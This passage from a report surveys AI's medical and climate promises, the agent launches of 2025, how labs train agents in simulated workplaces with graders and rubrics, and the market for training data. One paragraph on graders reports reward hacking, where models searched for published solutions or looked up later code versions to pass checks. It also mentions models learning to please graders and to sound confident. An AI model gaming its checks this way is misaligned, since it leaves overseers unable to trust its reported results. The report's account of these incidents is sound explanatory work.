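He concedes that several things limit how fast progress can go. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Some fields lack data, which intelligence can't replace. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws, regulators and people's habits also slow things down. These limits are why he expects a tenfold acceleration but is very sceptical of a hundredfold one.

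The argument depends heavily on its first step. Suppose the big discoveries account for half of progress and AI makes them ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace. Biology as a whole then speeds up 5.5 times, and five to ten years bring 28 to 55 years of progress. Amodei argues that everything else in medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. That may be true over a long period, but for it to hold over five years, hospitals, manufacturers and ordinary laboratories would have to absorb ten inventions like CRISPR every year.

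His cancer forecast also goes further than his own method supports. He notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year, and suggests that AI could bring reductions of 95% or more. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% cut would take nearly 150 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of research at the recent pace.

### How long a drug takes, and where drugs fail

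Hassabis told Fortune that going from understanding a drug's target to having a medicine ready for the market takes ten years on average and costs billions of dollars, and that only about 10% of drugs succeed. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), a study by the industry association BIO, shows where the other 90% fail. It followed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020, counting from the first test in humans.

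| Stage | Main question | Programmes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe enough, and at what dose? | 52% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to help patients? | 29% |
| Phase III | Does the benefit hold up in a large trial? | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | 91% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 7.9%. The drugs that won approval took an average of 10.5 years from the first human test, so Hassabis's figure of ten years for the whole process is, if anything, optimistic. Even if an AI designed a perfect molecule overnight, testing the drug and getting it approved would still take most of that decade.

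AI might improve the odds at each stage instead. Jayatunga and colleagues, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase I. If 85% pass phase I and nothing else changes, overall success rises from 8% to 13%. In phase II, where most drugs fail, about 40% of AI-discovered molecules passed, but only about ten had got that far. Drugs often fail in phase II because the researchers were wrong about the disease, and a well-designed molecule doesn't help if it targets the wrong protein. Rawat, in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*, cites Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey, who attributes about a quarter of mid- to late-stage failures to unintended effects elsewhere in the body, which current AI models predict poorly.

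Amodei has a reply about trials, and it's a fairly good one. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The statistics support him. A standard rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group. A strong one with *d* = 0.8 needs 25. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months.

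But even a very effective drug can have rare side effects, and researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in a thousand. Some trials also have to continue until participants get sick. COVID was spreading so fast that unvaccinated volunteers caught it within weeks, but researchers can't show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's until people in the comparison group begin to develop it. Amodei hopes AI will find early biological signs that can stand in for such outcomes, though researchers would still need time to show that those signs predict the disease.

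### What AI has done for medicine

AlphaFold is still the best-known success. Google DeepMind's program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, a problem that biologists had worked on for 50 years. Finding the shape of one protein in the laboratory could take years. DeepMind released predictions for about 200 million of them for free, and more than three million researchers have used the program. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold is a specialised system that can't read a contract or plan an experiment. Hassabis told Fortune that knowing a protein's structure is only a small part of discovering a drug.

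Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet created in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into medicines, has missed its targets for starting clinical trials. Hassabis, who runs it, first expected them by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved that to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. In November he declined to give a new date for the first cancer drug and said the company would have more to announce in 2027. NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round* also reports that he wants a platform capable of "hundreds of drugs a year". The US regulator approves about 50 new drugs a year across all companies.

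Accounts differ on how far Isomorphic has got. NDTV describes the first cancer programme as still "near preclinical studies". The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* puts several candidates further along, in the final laboratory and animal studies required before a company can ask to test a drug on people. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports positive preclinical results "setting the stage for clinical entry". By all three accounts, no patient has taken an Isomorphic drug. A delay of a year or two is ordinary in drug development and doesn't show that the designs are bad. But it makes an end to disease by 2035 harder to believe, because a drug that enters trials in 2027 and takes the average time would reach the market around 2037.

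Insilico Medicine, a smaller company, is ahead. It used specialised AI to choose a target for a fatal lung-scarring disease and to design a molecule against it. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. NDTV reports that an AI-discovered drug from Insilico is now in a late-stage trial in China.

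General-purpose models have begun to do some of this specialised work. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded against 14. Between 22% and 35% of the designs bound, depending on the setup, compared with 10–15% in a typical project. OpenAI reported a similar experiment that November in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, with signs of binding on all five targets it tried. About 11% of its designs bound, according to a summary by UA.News of a report in *Nature*. The two rates can't be used to rank the companies' models, since some targets are much easier than others. OpenAI's models also had help from specialised ones, which supplied some sequences and helped choose candidates. Binding is an early step in developing a drug,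 and most drugs fail much later.

Another result bears more directly on Amodei's argument. Claude discovered a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. If it becomes a practical tool, a general model would have made the kind of discovery that Amodei thinks drives biology. CRISPR, however, needed years of further work after its discovery before it could treat anyone.

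The mathematical results of 2026 are the clearest evidence that general models can do original research. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October, as Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Mathematical results are easier to check than biological ones, because a computer can check a proof, while biologists have to wait for cells or organisms to grow.

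Drugmakers are unimpressed by the larger promises. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, recalled a technology executive who claimed that AI would cure 90% of human disease within seven years. "That's complete BS," he said in Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*. Vertex had given about 50 AI companies the same 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug, Rawat reports. The result is discouraging, but hard to interpret without knowing how many drugs Vertex's own chemists would have got from those compounds, or how recent the AI was. Anthropic and OpenAI have since bought biotechnology companies. Most of Anthropic's drug work, which includes treatments for rare childhood diseases, is still preclinical.

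Patients have benefited sooner from AI that helps with diagnosis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers and colleagues in January 2026, reports the full results of a randomised Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening in about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, a specialised program scored every scan for risk, and most low-risk scans went to only one radiologist. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Few of the promised benefits have evidence this strong, and this evidence is for a narrow program that left radiologists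 in charge.

Rare diseases suit language models better, because no doctor can remember thousands of them. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes DeepRare, an agent in which a general language model searches the medical literature, compares similar cases and uses specialised genetic software. Given only a description of the symptoms, DeepRare named the right disease first in 57% of cases. In 109 cases that included genetic data, its first answer was right in 71%, compared with 53% for Exomiser, a widely used program. The test cases had known diagnoses, and the agent may do worse with clinic patients whose disease nobody has described yet.

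### Climate: better tools and a growing electricity bill

No lab leader has set out an argument on climate as detailed as Amodei's on biology. He spends one paragraph of his essay on climate, describing a future in which AI improves clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat until cutting emissions costs far less than it does now. He admits that technology isn't the only obstacle. Many countries already have cheap solar power and still struggle to build power lines.

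DeepMind has worked on fusion, which would generate power by joining atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Degrave, Felici and colleagues, in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), trained a program in a simulator to control the magnets that hold superheated gas inside a Swiss experimental reactor. The program then held the gas in several shapes in the real machine, including some that engineers find difficult. In 2025 DeepMind began working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company building a larger reactor in Massachusetts. Besides controlling the gas, engineers still have to build reactors that survive years of use and produce electricity at a competitive price, and no fusion plant supplies a grid yet.

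Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at DeepMind predicted 2.2 million crystal structures in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), and rated about 380,000 of them as stable. Some might improve batteries or solar cells. But when the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample in 2024, they found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful. The list can still help chemists choose which materials to investigate, but someone has to make each one and find a use for it.

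Weather forecasting has gone better. DeepMind's GenCast produces a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on one AI chip, and *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024) reported that it beat the leading European system on 97% of the measures compared. Good forecasts also help electricity grids, because wind power is worth more when its owner can promise a delivery in advance. In 2019 DeepMind said that predicting output 36 hours ahead had raised the value of Google's wind power by roughly 20%. These systems are also specialised, and people mostly use better forecasts to cope with bad weather rather than to prevent climate change.

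Training and running AI takes a great deal of electricity. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (April 2025), estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 for all uses, including AI, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expected this to grow by about 15% a year, mainly because of AI, to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today. The agency estimated that data centres' electricity use caused 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, and expected this to reach 300 million by 2035, or as much as 500 million if AI grows faster.

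Agents add to the demand for electricity because they call a model repeatedly. Google said in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours. An agent that made 200 such calls would use 48 watt-hours, about as much as a laptop uses in an hour. The real figure is probably higher, since each call in a long task includes much more text than a typical prompt.

The companies' reports show how hard it is to cut emissions while growing this fast. Google's 2025 environmental report states that its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, while the emissions it attributes to their energy use fell by 12% because more of its clean-power projects had started operating. Google's total emissions, as counted for its climate target, were still 51% above their 2019 level. Microsoft reported in 2025 that its emissions had risen 23% since 2020, despite its promise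 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. Much of its difficulty comes from building data centres, because producing the concrete, steel and chips causes emissions.

The Energy Agency estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, such as those that tune factories, buildings and power plants, could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, roughly three to five times what it expects data centres to emit. But it also warned that nothing currently ensures such wide use. The data centres are already under construction, while the savings depend on thousands of factory owners and grid operators changing how they work. Even the full saving would be useful but far from "fixing the climate", since it would equal about 5% of emissions from energy.

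### Whether the benefits need AGI

Most of the proven benefits so far came from programs that do one thing. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Building on this record in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that high intelligence, generality and autonomy are dangerous when combined in one system, and that "tool AI" lacking at least one of the three could deliver most of what people want. On this view, society could have AlphaFold and the Swedish screening program, and pursue a cure for cancer, without trying to automate most jobs.

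The labs reply that a tool speeds up only one step, and its users still have to wait for the next. So Amodei insists on a virtual biologist that would work on every step from the first hypothesis to the design of the trial. Hassabis also puts generality first. "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else," he says in Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Anthropic is already selling the idea to drug companies. At the launch of its research product Claude Science in June 2026, a manager told them that Claude could "run the work" rather than help with it, MedCity News (2026) reports.

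Both sides can cite AlphaFold, which solved protein structure prediction years ago, while regulators still haven't approved an AI-designed drug. To the labs, this shows that one brilliant tool isn't enough. A drugmaker might answer that much of what remains is waiting for trials, which a virtual biologist would also have to do. They disagree about how much of the delay comes from a shortage of good ideas. Claude's possible gene-editing discovery and the success of general models at protein design favour the labs on this point. If such models keep finding things that specialists have missed, the case for generality in research will get much stronger. That would still be a case only for automating biologists' work, and the labs would need another reason to automate everyone else's.

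One possible reason is money, since frontier models are expensive and companies will pay for office work long before anyone can sell them a cure. Xataka's *Los consejeros delegados de las farmacéuticas no se creen que la IA* quotes Altman as saying that he wants the cures for cancer and Alzheimer's and so doesn't want to stop technological progress. This argument holds only if slowing the race to AGI would also slow the medical work, and Isomorphic Labs suggests that the two can be separated, at least partly. It has raised about $7.7 billion from outside investors and Alphabet to design drugs, and it doesn't sell virtual employees. But it relies on Google's computing power and on research that Google paid for while pursuing AGI.

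## 2025: virtual employees are announced, and how agents are trained for office work

By the end of 2024 the labs had models that could reason at length and models that could use a mouse and keyboard. In 2025 their leaders began promising virtual employees. To build them, the labs spent heavily on simulated workplaces, where a model practises office tasks and a grader scores the results.

### The announcements

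On 6 January 2025, Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He was more careful about the year ahead, writing that he believed the first agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". Some reporters left out the "may", and NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) stated that agents "will" join the workforce. Materially changing a company's output is a much higher bar than joining the workforce, which an agent arguably does as soon as somebody gives it work.

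Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei described a "virtual collaborator" that would write and test code, talk to co-workers, draft documents and emails, and check in with its user "every once in a while". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*, he suspected, but did not promise, that a very strong version would arrive in 2025, perhaps by mid-year. He was also relatively confident that models would gradually become better than people at almost everything within two or three years. In April, his colleague Jason Clinton told Axios that virtual employees, with the accounts and memories described earlier, would start appearing on corporate networks within a year.

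Google, by contrast, planned an assistant for one person's chores and did not present it as a new member of staff. In May it announced that it wanted to turn its Gemini app into a "universal AI assistant" that would plan and act for its user on any device and take care of "mundane admin" (Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*). Pichai (2025), in *Google I/O 2025*, defined agents as systems that act "on your behalf and under your control", and his main example was hunting for an apartment.

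Elon Musk went further than the other lab heads in August, when he announced Macrohard, a "purely AI" software company. He reasoned that since companies like Microsoft manufacture no hardware themselves, "it should be possible to simulate them entirely with AI", Quartz reported. His reasoning leaves out that a software company also negotiates contracts, wins over customers and answers to courts. Musk later made Macrohard a joint project of xAI and Tesla, with xAI's Grok model as a high-level "navigator" for AI that Tesla develops, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk unveils joint Tesla-xAI project ‘Macrohard’, eyes software disruption*.

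In April, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that trains no frontier models, announced in *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that they would build the simulated workplaces, tests and data needed for "the full automation of the economy". They called the potential market "absurdly large", since American workers earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion. They were betting that most of AI's value would come from ordinary labour rather than from what Amodei called "geniuses in a data center". Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Besiroglu drew plenty of abuse for describing the goal as the "full automation of all work". The founders acknowledged that current models were unreliable, coped badly with long contexts and could not carry out long plans "without going off the rails".

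### The agents that came out

| Month in 2025 | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI's Operator | used a web browser to fill in forms, shop and make bookings |
| February | OpenAI's deep research | searched the web for up to half an hour and wrote a report with sources |
| February | Anthropic's Claude Code | read and edited a programmer's files and ran the code (general release in May) |
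| May | OpenAI's Codex | worked on several coding tasks at once, each in its own copy of the code |
| May | Google's Jules | worked on coding tasks in the background |
| May | Google's Project Mariner | used a browser for up to ten tasks at once |
| July | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | combined Operator with deep research, and made spreadsheets and slides |

None of these had a standing role in a company. A year after Altman's post, Newport took it for granted in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the forecast had failed, and recalled that OpenAI's product chief had promised help with paperwork and hotel bookings. Programming was the big exception. Anthropic said in December that, six months after its general release, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The way labs train agents explains much of the difference.

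### Practising on a simulated accounts system

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The model then knows what an invoice is and can describe how to check one, but it has had little practice at checking one, because published text mostly shows finished work. For example, a contract may be on the web, but there is no record of the clicks and mistakes someone made while comparing it with an invoice.

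The practice comes from reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment as a set of actions the model can take, along with the files and software that determine what those actions do. A task adds an instruction and a grader that scores the result.

The cleaning firm's invoice from the first section can serve as an example. The firm charged €3,840 but was owed only €3,360, because it had used the wrong rate and billed too many hours. To train a model on this case, a lab could proceed as follows:

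1. **Build the environment.** Engineers make a working copy of an accounting program and fill it with invented suppliers, contracts, emails and a sign-in log.
2. **Write the task.** The instruction is to approve whatever the company owes on the June invoice and dispute the rest.
3. **Write the check.** When an attempt ends, a program inspects the records. The attempt passes only if the ledger has a single approved entry of €3,360, the other €480 is marked as disputed, the supplier has received a query, and nothing else has changed.
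4. **Sample attempts.** The lab starts 64 identical copies, and the model tries the task in each. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Suppose 38 approve the full amount, 15 notice the wrong rate but not the missing hours and approve €3,600, three enter the right amount twice, and eight pass.
5. **Score them.** Each pass counts as 1 and each failure as 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. By the formula given earlier for reasoning models, each pass scores +2.65 and each failure −0.38.
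6. **Update the model.** The lab adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the passing attempts more likely and the others less so.

In its simplest form, the update is

change in weights ∝ Σ *A* × ∇ log *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to an attempt, *A* is the attempt's score, and ∇ log *p* is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. Labs usually also limit how far one update can go, so that a few lucky attempts don't distort the model.

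Every step in an attempt gets the same score, so the model isn't told which steps mattered. The 64 scores add up to zero, so an opening step common to every attempt, such as reading the invoice, gets no net push. If the model opened the sign-in log in all eight passing attempts and in only three of the failures, that step gets a net push of about +20 (8 × 2.65 − 3 × 0.38), and the model becomes more likely to look for independent evidence of the hours. Opening an irrelevant file in a passing attempt also gets a push, and only further attempts will correct that mistake. The problem is worse in longer tasks, where hundreds of steps share one score.

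A task should be hard, but not so hard that the model never succeeds. If all 64 attempts fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time when training begins. At a 2% success rate, there is a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A lab therefore has to keep replacing tasks with harder ones as the model improves.

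The check also has to be hard to cheat. If the program in the example only looked for a disputed amount, the model could learn to dispute every invoice, so the lab should mix in some that are correct. Getting a high score without doing the work is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important mark of quality. Models had searched for published solutions, for example, or looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. (Models that learned to please their graders caused wider trouble in 2026, as a later section describes.)

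All these attempts are expensive. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost for a long task on which each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, at a price of $15 per million:

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 attempts = $480

If a lab uses the task in five training runs, the computing costs $2,400. Mechanize's founders concluded that it makes little sense to save money by buying $100 tasks. They have an interest in this conclusion because Mechanize sells expensive tasks, and they used the retail price of xAI's Grok 4, which is probably well above what the computing costs a lab. But even at a third of that price, a badly made $200 task would waste $800 of computing.

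Labs paid because the method worked. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that a year and a half of improvement in OpenAI's best models came from training done after pretraining.

### Why coding came first

Software projects already had automated tests that could grade a model's work and cost almost nothing to run. Programmers also keep a history of every change, so a lab can take the code as it was before someone fixed a bug, ask the model to fix the bug, and run the project's tests to check the fix.

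Kourabi and Patel explain how SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, does this automatically. It started with about 450,000 proposed changes from 30,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each project. The pipeline kept a change only if at least one test failed before it, all the failing tests passed after it, and no passing test broke. That left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. Developers can make more tasks by planting faults in working code, such as by removing a loop, and keeping the faults that break a test. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

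One founder told Barber and Denain that maths problems are even cheaper to produce, but that the skills transfer less well to other work. Office work is somewhere in between. A program can check whether a spreadsheet has the right totals or a customer's record has the right address, but not whether an email will annoy the customer.

For work like that, labs use rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. A rubric for the email to the cleaning firm might give four points for explaining the disputed €480 correctly, two for citing the contract, two for asking for a corrected invoice, and two for not accusing anyone of fraud. A person or another language model marks the email. An email that meets the first three criteria but accuses the owner of fraud scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8, and the lab can put that number into the same formula as a pass or a fail.

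Professionals write many of these rubrics. Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, trains models through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI labs. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes how she asks a model questions that patients and doctors might ask, and corrects answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts agree on a rubric with others in their field before they grade anything. Chiao sees the work as making AI safe enough to take over doctors' paperwork, not their jobs.

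A rubric covers only what its writers thought of, and a model trained to score well will exploit whatever they left out. If an AI grader gives higher scores to answers with a confident tone, the model may learn to sound confident. Even coding has this weakness, because a fix can pass every test and still be badly designed. When a good example is easier to get than a reliable score, labs can train the model to imitate the example instead. Imitation needs only one good attempt at a task, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts of differing quality.

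### The market for work data

Most of this material did not exist before 2025, so the labs had to pay people to make it. For a project code-named Mercury, OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models, according to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025). Experts at Mercor, an AI training startup, can earn several hundred dollars an hour. Investors valued Mercor at about $10 billion in October 2025 and at $20 billion in November 2026, when it raised another $750 million (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026).

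Other suppliers copy software. A simple imitation of a website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a faithful copy of a complicated product, such as the messaging program Slack, can cost around $300,000. Single tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. Labs pay four or five times the normal price for exclusive use of an environment. ForkLog reports that the supplier Turing had built more than 1,000 training copies of software, from Airbnb to Excel. A source told The Information that another start-up, Fleet, went from $1 million in annualised revenue to more than $60 million within months.

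Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys training environments from more than a dozen companies, partly to push prices down, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more. Google has less need to copy office software because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail. Chinese labs buy from many of the same suppliers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* puts American companies' sales to these labs at roughly half a billion dollars, and notes that a buyer can save computing power by choosing an environment that has already worked for Anthropic or OpenAI.

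Many of the training environments that labs can buy are poor. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that suppliers let an AI write it and barely check the result. Ross Taylor, a former research lead at Meta, said that even the best public environments usually need serious modification before they work, and OpenAI's Sherwin Wu was betting against environment start-ups because he thought research changes too fast for them to serve labs well (Greenbot's *Silicon Valley turns to virtual environments to teach AI*). Fleet's growth suggests that Wu was too pessimistic about demand, at least in the short run.

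Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said labs were dissatisfied with simulated offices because the experts who acted out tasks did not reproduce the disorder of a real company, according to Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026). So the labs and their suppliers started buying real companies' emails, chats and documents. Start-ups that shut down have received $10,000 to $100,000 each for theirs (Jacobs, in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*). Inc. Russia reports that the data company Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on such records within a year and pays $100,000 to $2 million for those of a medium-sized company. In one arrangement, Micro1 freezes a company's records at a chosen date and supplies them as an environment, so the model has to pick up the work in the middle, as a new employee would.

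The most prominent sale involved Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google won the bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal records with a bid of $10 million (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). Mercor had offered $7.5 million. ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data* lists 100 million emails, 500 million chat messages and 30 million lines of code among the records. Micro1 then offered $2.5 million more than Google, and the flight attendants' union objected that the records contained its members' private information. By early November, the sale was on hold.

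Google says a third party will remove all personal information first. This is harder with emails than with a customer database, because an email about a shift change may also mention a medical appointment or a divorce. Employees rarely get a share of the money or a say in the sale. Meta tried collecting its own staff's keystrokes and mouse movements, but suspended the project after more people inside the company gained access to the data than it had intended (IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026)).

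It isn't clear that real records are worth the trouble. They avoid some errors found in invented ones, such as references to dates that don't exist. But VirasoroVirtual's *Las startups que cierran venden sus datos a laboratorios de IA* (October 2026) reported that nobody had published a comparison of models trained on the two kinds, and that buyers' offers for the same material varied greatly.

Estimates of the whole market vary just as much. The research firm Gartner estimates that spending on AI data was less than $1 billion in 2025 and expects almost $6.5 billion in 2027. An analyst at PitchBook told Gold in February 2026 that the business was worth at least $17 billion, and Micro1's chief executive claims that buyers already spend $40–50 billion a year. Gartner must be counting something narrow, since the supplier Surge alone had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dataconomy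 (2025). Micro1 has an incentive to give a high figure. The labs' own budgets are a better guide. Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report that Barber and Denain cite. That is much less than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

### Whether enough data would do it

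All this spending rests on the assumption that, given enough of the right data, the "current suite of algorithms is sufficient to automate white-collar work", as Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said on a podcast in 2025 (Nolan, June 2025, *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans*). He expected the number of office workers to fall within five years even if AI progress stalled. His colleague Trenton Bricken agreed that automation would come within that time.

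Training an AI to do an office job could cost much less than employing people to do it. Suppose a bookkeeping clerk's job consists of 500 kinds of task, and a lab buys 50 versions of each. That makes 25,000 tasks, about as many as DeepSeek used for coding, which would cost $50 million at $2,000 each. Adding Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of computing per task brings the total to $110 million. The United States has about 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks, who together earn roughly $75 billion a year. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the data would still cost much less than a year of their wages.

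Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the podcast, disagreed with his guests. He and Douglas had both invested in Mechanize, so neither had a financial reason to doubt the value of data. In an essay that June, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his own work, such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips. They did a passable job, but he could not teach them to do it better. He argued that human assistants are valuable mostly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong. He guessed that AI would not learn on the job as easily as a person until 2032.

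Buying more general data doesn't answer this objection, which is about when and where learning happens. A clerk at a particular company might learn in March that the owner of the cleaning firm takes offence at emailed complaints and has to be phoned. No lab could have put that in a training set the year before. The scaffold can save it as a note, which works well for facts but less well for a skill such as sensing which invoices look odd. A company could also train a model on its own tasks, and Foody predicts that every company will need a way to do so. But then the cost is no longer spread over 1.5 million clerks, and a firm that employs three won't pay millions for an environment.

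Another objection is that people can't always explain what they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". This is a serious problem for anyone who writes rules or rubrics, but a smaller one for reinforcement learning. Nobody could tell AlphaGo how a strong player judges a position, but it learned to judge positions anyway because every game ended in a win or a loss. Tacit knowledge is mainly a problem for work that has no such result to check.

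Judgement is harder to train because the results of a decision are hard to check. If a manager drops a supplier, the consequences may take a year to appear, and nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. Graders can use a rubric to reward a memo that resembles what experts would write, but not to determine whether the decision was right. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether training an agent for a month's work would require an environment that lasts a month. It wouldn't have to, because a simulated supplier can answer in seconds. But if another language model plays the supplier, the agent learns how a language model reacts to a complaint, and a real supplier may react quite differently.

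Kourabi and Patel think AI will mostly help consultants and software engineers rather than replace them, but they are much less hopeful for people with short, repetitive tasks, such as call-centre staff. They point to radiology, which many people expected AI to automate years ago, but which turned out to involve much more than reading scans.

AI's progress in software has since largely matched Douglas's expectations, but software work is the easiest to score and has the most data, so this is weak evidence about the jobs his critics had in mind. His claim about the algorithms of 2025 can also no longer be tested cleanly, because the labs have kept improving their methods while buying the data.

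## How well agents do paid work: tests from 2024 to 2026

An agent can score well in training and still produce work that no client would pay for. Since 2024, researchers have tested agents on tasks closer to paid work, including past freelance jobs, assignments written by professionals and, in one case, running a real shop. In 2026 the best agents scored about 16% on one of these tests and about 85% on another, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing what each test involved.

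### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for paying clients. Its creators work mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. They recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Every project includes a brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. The professionals reported that the projects took more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth $143,991. Half took longer than 11.5 hours, and the average was 29.

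The agent gets the brief and the files, and may not ask questions. Three judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

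Judges agreed with one another 94% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because nearly every submission failed in the first round. Judges who rejected everything would have agreed every time. More reassuringly, the researchers rechecked every pass and found no wrongly rejected work in a random sample of 50 projects.

Manus, a general-purpose agent, passed a project to make a pair of Halloween adverts for Facebook. The client supplied pictures of recipes and asked for a playful design that combined them with the words "Spooktacular sale", a 20% discount and a coupon code. Manus made acceptable adverts with an image generator. The client needed only the finished images, and anyone could see whether they included the discount and the code.

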